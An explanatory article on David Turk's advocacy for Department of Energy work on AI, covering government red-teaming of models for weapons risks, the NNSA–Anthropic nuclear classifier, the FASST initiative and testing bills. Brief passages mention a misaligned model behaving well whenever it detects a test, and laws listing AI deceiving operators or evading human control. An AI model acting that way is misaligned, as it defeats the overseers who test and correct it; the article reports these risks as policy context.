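# David Turk on artificial intelligence at the US Department of Energy and the FASST initiative

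## Who is David Turk, and why does the Department of Energy work on AI?

David M. Turk is an American lawyer who served as US Deputy Secretary of Energy, the second-ranking post in the Department of Energy (DOE), from March 2021 to January 2025. He also spoke for the department on artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2023 he argued to a Senate committee that DOE's laboratories have computers, data and expert staff that companies lack, and that the government should use them to build AI for science and to test AI models for dangerous abilities. DOE later promoted a programme called FASST to fund this work.

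### Career

Turk grew up in Rock Falls, Illinois, and earned a law degree from the University of Virginia in 1999. From 2001 to 2007 he worked for two senators, Joe Biden and Kent Conrad, and he also served as staff director of a House subcommittee on national security. During the Obama administration he was a senior director at the National Security Council and a deputy special envoy for climate change at the State Department, where he also worked on limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. He first worked at DOE in those years, as deputy assistant secretary for international climate and technology. In October 2016 he joined the International Energy Agency, a Paris-based body that advises governments on energy, where he became deputy executive director.

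President Biden nominated Turk as Deputy Secretary in February 2021. The Senate confirmed him on 24 March by 98 votes to 2, with Josh Hawley and Rand Paul voting against. Republicans later criticised Turk's part in the early 2024 pause on approvals for liquefied natural gas exports.

Turk left office when the Biden administration ended on 20 January 2025 and took up a fellowship at Columbia University. That October, *Top Biden energy official lands new environment post* (Bravender, 2025) reported that he would direct the environment programme of the Hewlett Foundation, a large Californian charity, from 1 December.

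Turk's background was in law, diplomacy, and energy and nuclear policy, and computing came with the job of deputy secretary. A deputy secretary helps the secretary run the department and takes over when the secretary is away. *David M. Turk*, a short biography from the Conservation Fund, a charity that lists Turk as a director, describes the role as chief operating officer of an organisation that spends $50 billion a year.

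A deputy secretary also serves at the president's request, which limits what anyone can infer about Turk's private opinions. In *Testimony of Deputy Secretary David Turk* (2023), Turk spoke "on behalf of" the department's vision and repeatedly credited the Biden-Harris Administration. The White House budget office reviews such testimony before officials deliver it, so the 2023 text is best read as the administration's position.

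Turk's later testimony to the House Energy and Commerce Committee is a partial check on how far he shared it. He testified in April 2025, three months after leaving office. Turk (2025) cited the 2023 testimony in a footnote and repeated, almost word for word, its sentence about new grid devices making energy systems harder to plan. On that subject at least, he was still content with what he had said as an official.

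### A civilian agency with nuclear secrets

Energy policy is only part of DOE's work. The department pays for much of the country's research in physics, chemistry and materials, and it owns 17 national laboratories, most of them run by contractors such as universities. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the country's nuclear arsenal and works to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. DOE also has an intelligence branch, which, like the CIA, is part of the US intelligence community.

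DOE's odd combination of nuclear weapons work and open science goes back to the Second World War. The Manhattan Project, the crash programme to build the atomic bomb, created laboratories such as Los Alamos and Oak Ridge under the Army. After the war Congress decided that civilians should control the bomb, and in 1946 it transferred the programme to a new Atomic Energy Commission. Turk described the commission as having a dual mission, to keep America ahead in nuclear weapons and to support open science, with both secret and public research in one organisation. DOE inherited both missions when Congress created the department in 1977. Its staff still design and maintain warheads, and it grants its own security clearances for nuclear information, while many of the same laboratories publish freely and host visiting academics.

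By 2023 the department was already using AI in each of these lines of work. At Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, a team with university and industry partners built a language model to process virus genomes instead of human sentences, and used it to track how the virus behind COVID-19 evolved. Fusion researchers, who are trying to generate power from the reaction that heats the sun, trained models to predict when the hot gas inside a reactor would become unstable. Turk also told senators that AI had cut some analysis of weapons materials at the NNSA laboratories from weeks to seconds. He did not identify the analysis or the method in his testimony, so outsiders cannot check that figure.

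### The four assets

Turk's case for a larger role rested on four things that DOE already had: supercomputers, software, data and people.

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its predictions improve. A single chip would take too long, so developers divide the work among thousands of chips joined by fast connections, which is how supercomputers are built. Testing a model also takes computing power, since testers may need to ask it many thousands of questions.

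Turk said that DOE ran four of the world's ten fastest openly benchmarked supercomputers. The fastest of these was Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. In 2022 it became the first computer acknowledged to reach exascale, or at least a billion billion calculations a second (an "exaflop"). The others were Summit, Sierra and Perlmutter, which ranked fifth, sixth and eighth on the June 2023 list from TOP500 (2023), a twice-yearly world ranking.

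Those rankings have since changed. LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen that first appeared in June, leads the November 2026 list from TOP500 (2026) at 2.198 exaflops. DOE holds the next three places with El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California (1.809 exaflops), Frontier (1.353) and Aurora at Argonne (1.012). The top ten's speed and power figures are unchanged from the June edition, TOP500 (2026). The department has gone from four machines in the top ten to three and has lost first place, though it owns three of the world's five listed exascale machines.

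One of Turk's forecasts was too optimistic. He told the committee that a second exascale machine would arrive in 2023 with twice Frontier's capacity. According to TOP500's *Frontier keeps top spot*, that machine, Aurora, became the second exascale system only on the 63rd list, in mid-2024, and it remains slower than Frontier. Its theoretical maximum of 1.98 exaflops is also slightly below Frontier's 2.06.

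**Software.** Frontier has about nine million processor cores, and an ordinary program would leave nearly all of them idle. Over 1,000 people on DOE's $1.8 billion Exascale Computing Project rewrote scientific programs and their underlying tools to use such machines. Much of this software simulates physical things such as earthquakes, new materials and nuclear weapons. Simulations can supply training examples where real experiments are slow, costly or forbidden, and can test whether a design generated by an AI model would work. AI companies have their own software for training large models, so DOE's software is most useful when a model has to work alongside physics simulations.

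**Data.** DOE runs 34 user facilities, large shared instruments such as X-ray sources and particle accelerators that outside scientists can apply to use. Turk called the department the largest producer of scientific data, both classified and unclassified. The unclassified data could be used to train models in subjects that the public internet, the usual source of training text, barely covers. The classified data matters more for testing, because a tester can't judge whether a chatbot's advice on building a nuclear weapon is right without knowing the correct answer, much of which is secret.

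The same testimony describes one NNSA laboratory as still developing a system to manage all of its own data across different levels of secrecy. This suggests that in 2023 the data held across all 17 laboratories was still some way from being ready to train a model.

**People.** The laboratories employ more than 70,000 people, whom Turk called the most important of the four assets. That total includes support staff, and his testimony does not give the number who work on AI. Their value lies mostly in their knowledge of subjects other than AI. A chemist or weapons designer can spot the sentence in a model's answer that would help an attacker, or the step in a proposed experiment that would fail. Some also know AI well. Rick Stevens, who oversaw computing at Argonne, argued at the same hearing that the laboratories had an important role in building a trustworthy national AI capability (*Testimony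 of Rick Stevens*, 2023).

### How DOE's computers compare with private ones

In 2023, Turk spoke of DOE's "world-leading computing capabilities". The phrase was fair for scientific simulation, but it needs a lot of qualification for AI, partly because of how the TOP500 ranks supercomputers.

The ranking times each machine on a large set of linear equations, using 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 digits. Simulations need that accuracy because small errors build up over millions of steps. AI training can use much less precise numbers, of 16 or even 8 bits, and much of AI chips' speed comes from this. A machine's rank can therefore change with the precision tested. LineShine came first "without a single GPU", according to James (2026), *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips on which most AI training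 runs. On a separate test that allows less precise numbers, LineShine came only fourth. DOE machines took the top three places on that test in November 2025, according to TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe's First Exascale System*.

But entry to the TOP500 is voluntary, and most AI companies don't submit their machines. Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, is the only machine in the top ten that belongs to a big AI developer or cloud company. Turk's phrase "openly benchmarked" was accurate, but it excluded most competing machines.

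Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, gathered records of about 500 AI supercomputers from company announcements, news reports and other public sources, and compared their theoretical speed at the numerical precisions AI uses. Companies' share of the computing power in the data rose from about 40% in 2019, when DOE's Summit was the leading machine, to 80% in 2025. The performance of the fastest private systems grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for the fastest public ones. El Capitan, the fastest public machine, had 22% of the computing power of Colossus, a Memphis data centre with 200,000 AI chips run by Elon Musk's company xAI. The records cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain, but Pilz and colleagues think the overall split between companies and the public sector is broadly representative.

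The gap has widened since. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates the capacity of the biggest private sites, which can be compared with the power figures that TOP500 lists for DOE's three exascale machines.

| Site | Owner | Electric power for computing (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | DOE (NNSA) | 30 |
| Frontier | DOE | 25 |
| Aurora | DOE | 39 |
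| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | about 1,037 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | about 946 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | about 824 |

Together the three DOE machines use about 93 megawatts, less than a tenth of New Carlisle's capacity. The comparison is rough because the private figures are estimates of how much power a site can draw, most of them accurate to within a factor of 1.4, and because a company may split a site among many jobs at once.

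Counting chips gives a similar result. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. If El Capitan has 22% of the computing power of a 200,000-chip Colossus, it equals about 44,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Prometheus site had the equivalent of about 760,000 in May 2026. On those numbers, El Capitan, the best public machine, has about 6% of the computing power of Prometheus, a leading private site. Epoch AI also finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

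DOE cannot turn all of its computing over to AI. El Capitan belongs to the NNSA, and work on the weapons stockpile takes priority on it. But the department has computers inside secure sites, where staff can train or test a model on classified material. Turk told the committee that the country would need its own classified AI models. A commercial data centre open to ordinary customers is not a suitable place to build them. This part of the claimed public advantage depends on who may see the data, so the growth of private computing weakens it much less than the part about speed.

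The DOE is adding new machines, though none would close the gap by itself. Lux, the first of two systems in a $1 billion deal with the chipmaker AMD, entered the November 2026 ranking at number 14 (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). Los Alamos will get two more, Mission and Vision, with Nvidia chips, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026). Argonne has the largest plan, a national centre with 100,000 GPUs. That is half as many chips as Colossus had in early 2025, though they would be newer. In July 2026 the laboratory was still asking industry for ideas on how to develop the centre. Smith's *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (2026) reported that most of the money would come from private investors.

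## What dangers did Turk see in AI, and what did Turk want government to do?

Turk made his case to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources on 7 September 2023. Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia, chaired the hearing, and John Barrasso of Wyoming was the senior Republican. The other witnesses were Rick Stevens of Argonne; Anna Puglisi, a former US counterintelligence officer who studied Chinese technology policy at Georgetown University; and Andrew Wheeler of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which builds supercomputers for DOE.

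Turk warned that China could overtake the United States in AI and that AI itself could cause harm. The harms he listed in his written testimony included threats to privacy and civil liberties, manipulated information and markets, biased decisions, and biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. Under questioning, he returned mostly to the weapons. According to Rev's transcript, *Senate Committee Hearing on AI and U.S. Competitiveness*, he told Lisa Murkowski of Alaska that one of the things that made him most nervous was AI helping less sophisticated people carry out more sophisticated attacks.

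### The argument for government testing

Turk's case for a public role started from that worry. If AI gives unskilled people some of an expert's abilities, a lack of expertise holds attackers back less than it used to. To judge how much a model helps attackers, a tester has to know what real attackers are trying to do and where they get stuck, and much of that information is classified. Companies also respond to what their customers want, and those customers do not pay for the damage when a stranger misuses a model. Turk concluded that the government needed its own ability to red-team AI models, which means trying to make a model do harm so that its developer can fix the weakness.

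The point about secrecy is most convincing for nuclear weapons, where governments hold the key knowledge and restrict it by law. It is weaker for biology, since scientists publish much of what an attacker would want to know, and for hacking, since companies employ many of the best specialists. The point about markets is a good reason to want an independent tester, but it doesn't show that DOE should be the tester.

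In a 2024 FedScoop interview, *Deputy Energy secretary sees role in counteracting AI industry's 'profit motive'*, Turk said companies would neglect uses of AI that help the public but earn little, so government should pay for those. He also thought that competition gave companies a reason to hurry, and that it would take a government to say "hold on, let's kick the tires". He wanted government experts to test models before release, with "the regulations in place", but did not say what the regulations should require.

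But DOE had its own interests. It was asking Congress to fund FASST, and when Manchin asked what guardrails could stop dangerous misuse, Turk replied that this was exactly why the government needed to invest in such capabilities. In written testimony, Stevens called DOE a "trusted neutral party" that could assess other people's models, but also expected the laboratories to become a primary developer of AI for science and national security. FedScoop noted that the laboratories were already working with OpenAI and Microsoft. A department that builds models and works with the companies it tests is less neutral than Stevens suggested, although it has no shareholders pressing it to release a model.

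Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri gave a different reason for doubting DOE. He used his time to ask about radioactive waste near a school in the St Louis area, and said the federal government had known of the contamination since the 1950s and misled residents about it. Hawley did not connect this to AI, but it is relevant to a proposal that relies on public trust in safety tests whose details would often be secret.

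### The classroom exercise on pandemics

Manchin's main example of AI risk was an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Students without scientific training had an hour to find out whether chatbots could help someone cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four possible pathogens, outlined how to make them from synthetic DNA, and named suppliers that were unlikely to screen orders. Turk called the exercise "a real eye-opener".

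Puglisi was more cautious. She said that many steps lie between having a genetic sequence and having something that could do large-scale damage. Manchin moved on to the next witness before she finished her answer. Her objection was a good one, because the exercise recorded only what the chatbots told the students and did not test whether the students could have carried out any of it.

Hong and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a later randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This supports Puglisi, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025. The result is weaker evidence about today's models, and a trial of that size could miss a modest effect.

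Developers have since become more worried about at least some kinds of weapon. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it treated that model as having reached the lower threshold, for known kinds of weapon. In November 2026 it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in ability. The first step of Turk's argument is still unproven for novices in a laboratory, but at least one leading developer takes the risk seriously enough to plan for it.

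### Misuse and loss of control

Stevens gave Manchin a different kind of answer about safety, describing two problems researchers had to solve. The first was assessing models at scale. Over 1,000 language models were circulating in the United States, too many for people to check by hand, so he proposed using supercomputers and other AI systems to do much of the checking. The second was alignment, or building models that reliably act in line with human values. "We don't know how to do it," he said, adding that companies, laboratories and universities didn't know either.

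Misuse and misalignment call for different tests. Turk was mainly concerned with people using a working model to do harm, and testers can look for that by asking the model dangerous questions. A misaligned model might do harm that nobody asked for, and might behave well whenever it detects a test.

In the statements cited here, Turk came close to the subject of an AI system escaping the control of the people running it, but did not discuss it. His 2023 written testimony mentions "unintended behaviors" and "appropriate human oversight", and he told FedScoop that government should check for unintended consequences. The word "alignment" appears once in the written testimony, where it refers to matching investments to policies. *One Page Summary of David M. Turk Testimony*, from April 2025, adds misinformation, deepfakes and models' factual errors to his concerns.

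The Biden administration did consider that possibility. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, defined a class of powerful models that could threaten national security. Its text in the Federal Register (2023) gives three examples: helping with weapons of mass destruction, powerful hacking, and evading human control through deception. Another part of the order listed threats for DOE to test for, which covered weapons, infrastructure and energy security but not evasion of control. Turk's emphasis matched his department's responsibilities, and they may fully explain it.

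### Chinese researchers in the laboratories

Barrasso questioned whether the laboratories could keep secrets. He said more than 4,000 Chinese nationals who were not US residents worked in them as of 2021, and asked Turk whether the benefit of their work outweighed the risk. The question was a fair test of Turk's proposal, because a laboratory that red-teams AI models will build up a record of exactly how to misuse them.

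In his questions, Barrasso said that 162 Chinese nationals had stolen sensitive material from Los Alamos. He was more careful in his prepared remarks, in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Barrasso* (2023), saying that China had targeted over 160 researchers at the laboratory since 1987 and that they had helped advance military technology after returning home. The two versions call for different defences, because security officers can investigate a theft, but a scientist who goes home with skills learned in legitimate research may have broken no law. Puglisi told another senator that US defences focus on spies and stolen objects, although know-how is more valuable.

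Turk listed three safeguards:

- DOE bars people who have taken part in foreign talent programmes, through which governments such as China's recruit scientists working abroad.
- It keeps a science and technology risk matrix, a ranking of research fields by sensitivity that goes beyond the rules on classified information and exports. AI was one of six fields that received extra protection, and DOE updated the list every year.
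- It has counterintelligence officers covering every laboratory.

Turk never directly answered whether the benefits outweighed the risks. He said that over 90% of top foreign AI doctoral students were still in the United States five years after graduating, though that figure covers students nationwide, not laboratory staff. Stevens added that over 60% of computer science graduate students in the country were born abroad, so a ban would leave the laboratories short of people. When Mazie Hirono of Hawaii asked whether the safeguards were adequate, Turk said that "we always need to do more".

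### What Executive Order 14110 asked of DOE

The executive order required much of what Turk had described and set deadlines for it. The table compares DOE's main duties under the order with what the department had reported by September 2024, mostly in its slide deck *DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2024).

| Duty | Deadline | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Build tools and testbeds to evaluate AI models for nuclear, biological, chemical and infrastructure threats | 270 days for a plan | Testbeds available; model testing listed among current work |
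| Start a pilot to train 500 new researchers by 2025 | 120 days | Pilot listed, with no count of trainees |
| Assess the risks of AI in energy infrastructure | 90 days, then yearly | Initial assessment delivered |
| Publish a report on AI and the electricity grid | 180 days | Published in April 2024 |
| Open an office to coordinate AI across the laboratories | 180 days | Opened in December 2023 |

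DOE also had to advise the Department of Homeland Security on AI and weapons of mass destruction, and help develop foundation models for science. Helena Fu, who directed the new office, told a House committee that DOE was already red-teaming models and working with the Commerce Department on ways to measure dangerous abilities. Otherwise, *Testimony of Helena Fu* (Fu, 2023) repeats much of Turk's Senate testimony word for word.

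The reports and the office are easy to confirm, but the quality of the evaluation tools is harder to judge because the slides include no test results. The order required DOE to carry out its testing plan only as far as "available appropriations" allowed, so it provided no new money for the work.

The order also did not give DOE a right to test anyone's model. Companies training the largest models had to tell the Commerce Department about their plans, their security and the results of their own red-teaming, but they could do so without giving DOE scientists access to the models. Until officials set a better threshold, the requirement applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations.

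President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended that reporting duty. The published reports and the testing that DOE had arranged by agreement with companies remained.

### Nuclear tests with AI companies

The best-documented of these agreements is between NNSA and Anthropic. Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that they began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later moved to a newer version. NNSA's experts tried to get the models to reveal information that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment.

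After a year of this, the two sides built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains how they did it without either side revealing its secrets. NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that it could share outside classified channels, and Anthropic built the classifier from it. Anthropic then tested the classifier on hundreds of invented conversations, so NNSA could check the results without seeing customers' messages.

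The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying conversations and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Those figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test conversations were worrying. In real use almost all conversations are harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms would matter, and a test with so few harmless examples could easily miss it. Anthropic did see some false alarms when it applied the classifier to part of its traffic, because news from the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons. A second step, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, cleared them. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

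Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the project in August, seven months after the order was revoked. The project is good evidence for Turk's claim that companies need government knowledge, since Anthropic itself said a private company would struggle to evaluate nuclear risks alone. It also shows that one willing company could get this help without a law requiring it.

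### From cooperation to a requirement

By April 2025 Turk no longer thought it was enough for companies to cooperate voluntarily. In his House testimony that month, he said they should work with the government's biological, chemical and nuclear experts to red-team new models. Voluntary cooperation had brought some progress, he said, "but we must do more and make this a requirement". He did not say which models the requirement should cover, who would run the tests or what would happen if a model failed.

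There are serious arguments against making the tests compulsory. The classifier depended on each side volunteering information, and a company under orders might hand over only the minimum. Few people have both the clearances and the skills to do the tests, so a broad requirement could leave companies waiting months. If the reasons for a bad result are classified, a company may be unable to challenge it. A US law would also have limited reach abroad, as Stevens told senators when they discussed labels for AI-generated content.

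Turk's view of competition suggests a reason to make testing mandatory. If testing is optional, a company that skips it gains time on its rivals, and the companies that most need checking may be the least likely to volunteer. Requiring tests only for the few most capable models would shorten the queue. The requirement would not cover foreign models, but that is a weak reason to leave American ones untested.

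US policy has since moved towards Turk's position, though Congress has not yet made testing compulsory. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess advanced models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). Compliance was voluntary, and the order gave officials no power to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

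The White House completed the detailed framework in August but had not published it by September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By October, outsiders doubted that it was still voluntary in practice. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) called it licensing in all but name and noted that the public did not know which models it covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that AI should rest on evidence people can verify rather than on faith in institutions, which is hard to reconcile with a secret framework.

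Pressure for a law came from both OpenAI and the Senate. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company wanted compulsory testing rules, including evaluations before release. A few days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would also override state AI laws. Senator Maria Cantwell, who had asked Turk in 2023 how DOE and the government's standards agency could work together on risk, made her own proposal for a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

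*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were under consideration at the start of December. All of them would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government testers inside companies, while the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would leave the checking to independent organisations. The SAFE AI Act would also address the subject Turk left out, by letting officials demand meaningful human oversight and limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force. In the meantime, a White House body called the SI Force has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

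Each of the three bills would create the mandatory system Turk wanted, but would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department rather than DOE.

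## What was FASST, and what became of it?

Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST) was a plan for the national laboratories to build their own AI models for science, energy and national security. Turk also wanted DOE to test companies' models, but FASST was the larger part of what he wanted it to do. DOE promoted the plan from September 2023 until the Biden administration ended. Congress never passed the bill that would have set it up, and in November 2025 President Trump started a similar programme, the Genesis Mission.

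### Origins

The idea came from the laboratories. Stevens told senators in 2023 that he and his colleagues had held seven meetings over four years, with more than 1,300 researchers from all 17 laboratories, over 30 universities and dozens of companies (Rev transcript). Six managers from six laboratories, including Stevens, led the report that followed, *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (Carter, Feddema and colleagues, May 2023). The report described six ways to use AI in research, ranging from fast approximations of slow physics simulations to robots that choose and run their own experiments. It also warned that AI specialists were leaving the laboratories for industry, and called for a major new initiative. The managers were well placed to know what the laboratories could do, but their employers would also have received much of the money for it.

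Turk presented that initiative to the Senate in September 2023. In his opening statement he said DOE had turned the researchers' advice into "a specific proposal for your consideration", which he called FASST. The name does not appear in his written testimony. The initiative's rough size was already known. *Recent Advances in Artificial Intelligence and the Department of Energy’s Role in* (Kaushik, 2023), a statement supporting the plan, described a programme costing several billion dollars a year.

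DOE launched FASST publicly on 7 May 2024 at an AI exhibition in Washington. It announced the roadmap on 16 July, promising "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems" (Department of Energy, *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence in Science, Security*, 2024).

### A model that "speaks physics and chemistry"

At the launch, Turk asked the audience to imagine a model like ChatGPT, except that "it speaks physics and chemistry" (Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*). ChatGPT learned English largely by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. A scientific model could learn similarly from the positions of atoms in crystals, readings from fusion experiments or the output of simulations. With enough examples, it might predict a new material's behavior much faster than a simulation or an experiment could.

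DOE planned to use multiple models rather than put all of science into one. Stevens gave 11 examples of possible models, covering subjects from particle physics to the electricity grid, and suggested that another model could combine their results. *‘AI for Science’ Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (AIP's FYI, 2024) reported his estimate that developing and evaluating each model would take about 100 people, and that DOE would need about 2,000 more staff in all.

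FASST had four "pillars": data, computing, trustworthy models and applications. One of DOE's examples was the search for battery materials. DOE and Microsoft had already designed a proof-of-concept material that used 70% less lithium. A search for a better one shows what each pillar was for.

The search would start with data. Laboratories have measured and simulated battery materials for decades, but teams record their results differently. FASST would have converted these records into a common format for training models and shared them with companies and outside scientists where security allowed. Failed experiments would be valuable too, because a model trained only on successes cannot learn what makes a material fail. DOE called the result "AI-ready" data. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who had left a DOE laboratory for the AI industry, added "whatever that means" to the term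 when he listed the pillars on his website (Lockwood).

The next part was computing power to train the model and then run detailed simulations of the materials it suggested. DOE wanted new, more energy-efficient supercomputers. Stevens said that building the FASST models could "completely consume" both of the exascale machines run by DOE's Office of Science, so other researchers would need new ones.

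The pillar for trustworthy models covered whether the predictions were reliable. Testers could leave some materials with known properties out of the training data, then check whether the model predicted those properties correctly. They would also need to know how it performed on materials unlike any in its training data, where it might make wrong predictions with high confidence. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, have since said that DOE should set passing standards before testing a model for a particular task, and keep testing throughout the model's life. The pillar also covered security, since a model that is good at designing useful chemicals may also be good at designing poisons.

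Applications meant adapting a general model of materials to a particular job. In a method called inverse design, battery researchers could list the properties they wanted, such as little lithium and a low risk of fire, and ask the model for materials that had them. Robots could make and test the best candidates, and their results would go back into the data. This speeds up the search, but a manufacturer would still have to produce the material cheaply and show that the battery lasted for years.

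### The Department of Energy AI Act

Senators Manchin and Murkowski introduced the bill to set up FASST on 10 July 2024. In its original form, U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) would have required DOE to:

- start FASST within 180 days, with the four pillars as its components;
- open at least eight AI research centres at national laboratories, each with at least $30 million a year for five to seven years;
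- run a programme to evaluate and reduce the risks of AI, in consultation with defence, intelligence and other departments;
- hire and train at least 500 new researchers.

It authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in all. The guaranteed minimum for eight centres was $240 million a year, a tenth of the total, so DOE would have had a lot of freedom in how to spend the rest.

The risk programme had to study seven abilities of AI systems. Several concerned weapons, hacking and official secrets, much like Turk's warnings. Two others were the ability to deceive a human operator or work against the operator's goals, and the ability to act autonomously in ways that conflict with human intentions. The bill therefore gave DOE a role in studying loss of control, which Turk's statements did not cover.

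The bill's definition of a foundation model was a poor fit for science. A model needed at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and had to be good at tasks that pose a serious risk to the country, or easy to modify so that it was. Many scientific models are far smaller, and a model for finding battery materials might not have met the definition. Lockwood (2024), in *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or*, complained that DOE experts spoke of trillion-parameter models but cited papers about models with a few billion, which take a couple of hours to train.

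### What happened to the money

After a US law authorises money, Congress still has to appropriate it separately, usually each year, and can provide less than the authorised amount or nothing. An earlier law had authorised about $262 million for DOE's AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, according to a copy published by PolicyRisk. The new bill would have raised the authorised amount about ninefold.

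President Biden's budget request for the same year included $455 million for AI-related projects across DOE, 53% more than the department spent in 2023, according to AIP's FYI. That implies DOE spent about $297 million in 2023, so the increase was roughly $158 million. Press coverage of the launch linked the $455 million to FASST, but FASST's share would have been part of that total, and DOE gave no separate figure for it at the launch.

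Congress did not pass a normal budget for that year. In March 2025 it extended the previous year's spending levels for most of the government, which left no room for a large new programme. DOE had already paid for smaller AI projects from its existing budget, including $67 million for a group of science projects in October 2024 (FORNL (2024)).

Even earlier, on 21 November 2024, Manchin's committee had sent the full Senate a revised bill that kept FASST, the eight centres and the risk programme, but dropped both the $2.4 billion a year and the $30 million minimum for each centre. If it had passed, FASST would have had a legal basis but no stated budget. The revised bill also added counterintelligence reviews for some foreign visitors to the laboratories.

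The Senate bill did not pass. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) lists no vote, and its last entry is the bill's placement on the Senate calendar that November. The bill and its House companion expired with that Congress in January 2025, when Manchin also left the Senate.

### Objections to FASST

Divyansh Kaushik, the policy specialist who had backed the plan in 2023, told Axios that $455 million was only a starting point and that FASST would arguably need tens of billions of dollars over five years.

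Lockwood doubted that DOE should try to match the companies at all. Meta had trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in 54 days, and he estimated that Frontier would need at least three to six months for the same job, with every other project on the machine stopped. Shaun Gleason of Oak Ridge told senators in September 2024 that his laboratory had worked with AMD and Microsoft on software to train a trillion-parameter model on Frontier (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research, Application*, 2025). This showed that such training was technically possible, but it did not address Lockwood's concern that it would displace other research.

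DOE replied that it did not want to build another chatbot. Stevens said companies were interested in models for science but "can't afford to do it". Lockwood proposed instead using companies' large models to generate training examples for small scientific models, which DOE could then train with its own data and computers. That would have suited FASST's likely budget much better, but it would also have made DOE depend on companies for the most capable models. Turk had argued for a public role partly to avoid that dependence.

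Lockwood also thought DOE was too slow. It asked for bids to build Frontier in 2018, and the machine first appeared in the world rankings in June 2022. xAI and Nvidia took less than three weeks to get from the first rack of equipment to the first job on an exascale machine. The comparison is unfair to DOE, because its four years also include design and purchasing. Still, four years is a long time in AI, and a FASST computer bought the same way might have been out of date when it arrived.

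Kaushik also warned that a model trained on classified data could give adversaries "a single point of attack". Agencies normally divide their secrets so that a thief or a disloyal employee can reach only some of them. A model trained on all of them might retain traces of each, and an attacker would need to steal only one file.

In its public comment, the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, noted that attackers can sometimes work backwards from a model to its training data (SIIA, 2024). It recommended techniques that let a model learn from several datasets without gathering them in one place. DOE could also have trained separate models on separate sets of secrets, though this would have lost some of the benefit of combining them.

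It is hard for outsiders to judge whether DOE could have protected such a model. Barrasso told the September 2024 hearing that in April 2023 MITRE, a government contractor, had produced an unclassified report on counterintelligence at the laboratories. He said that the Energy Secretary then classified the report and that DOE refused his request to release it.

Manchin worried about paying two agencies for the same thing, and saw this as a reason to choose DOE. He asked witnesses whether Congress had given the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, money to recreate what DOE already had. Fu, of DOE's AI office, said the agencies complemented each other because NSF gave grants and trained researchers, while DOE ran large team projects aimed at particular problems. DOE had also kept its Summit supercomputer running longer so that researchers in an NSF-led pilot could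 use it.

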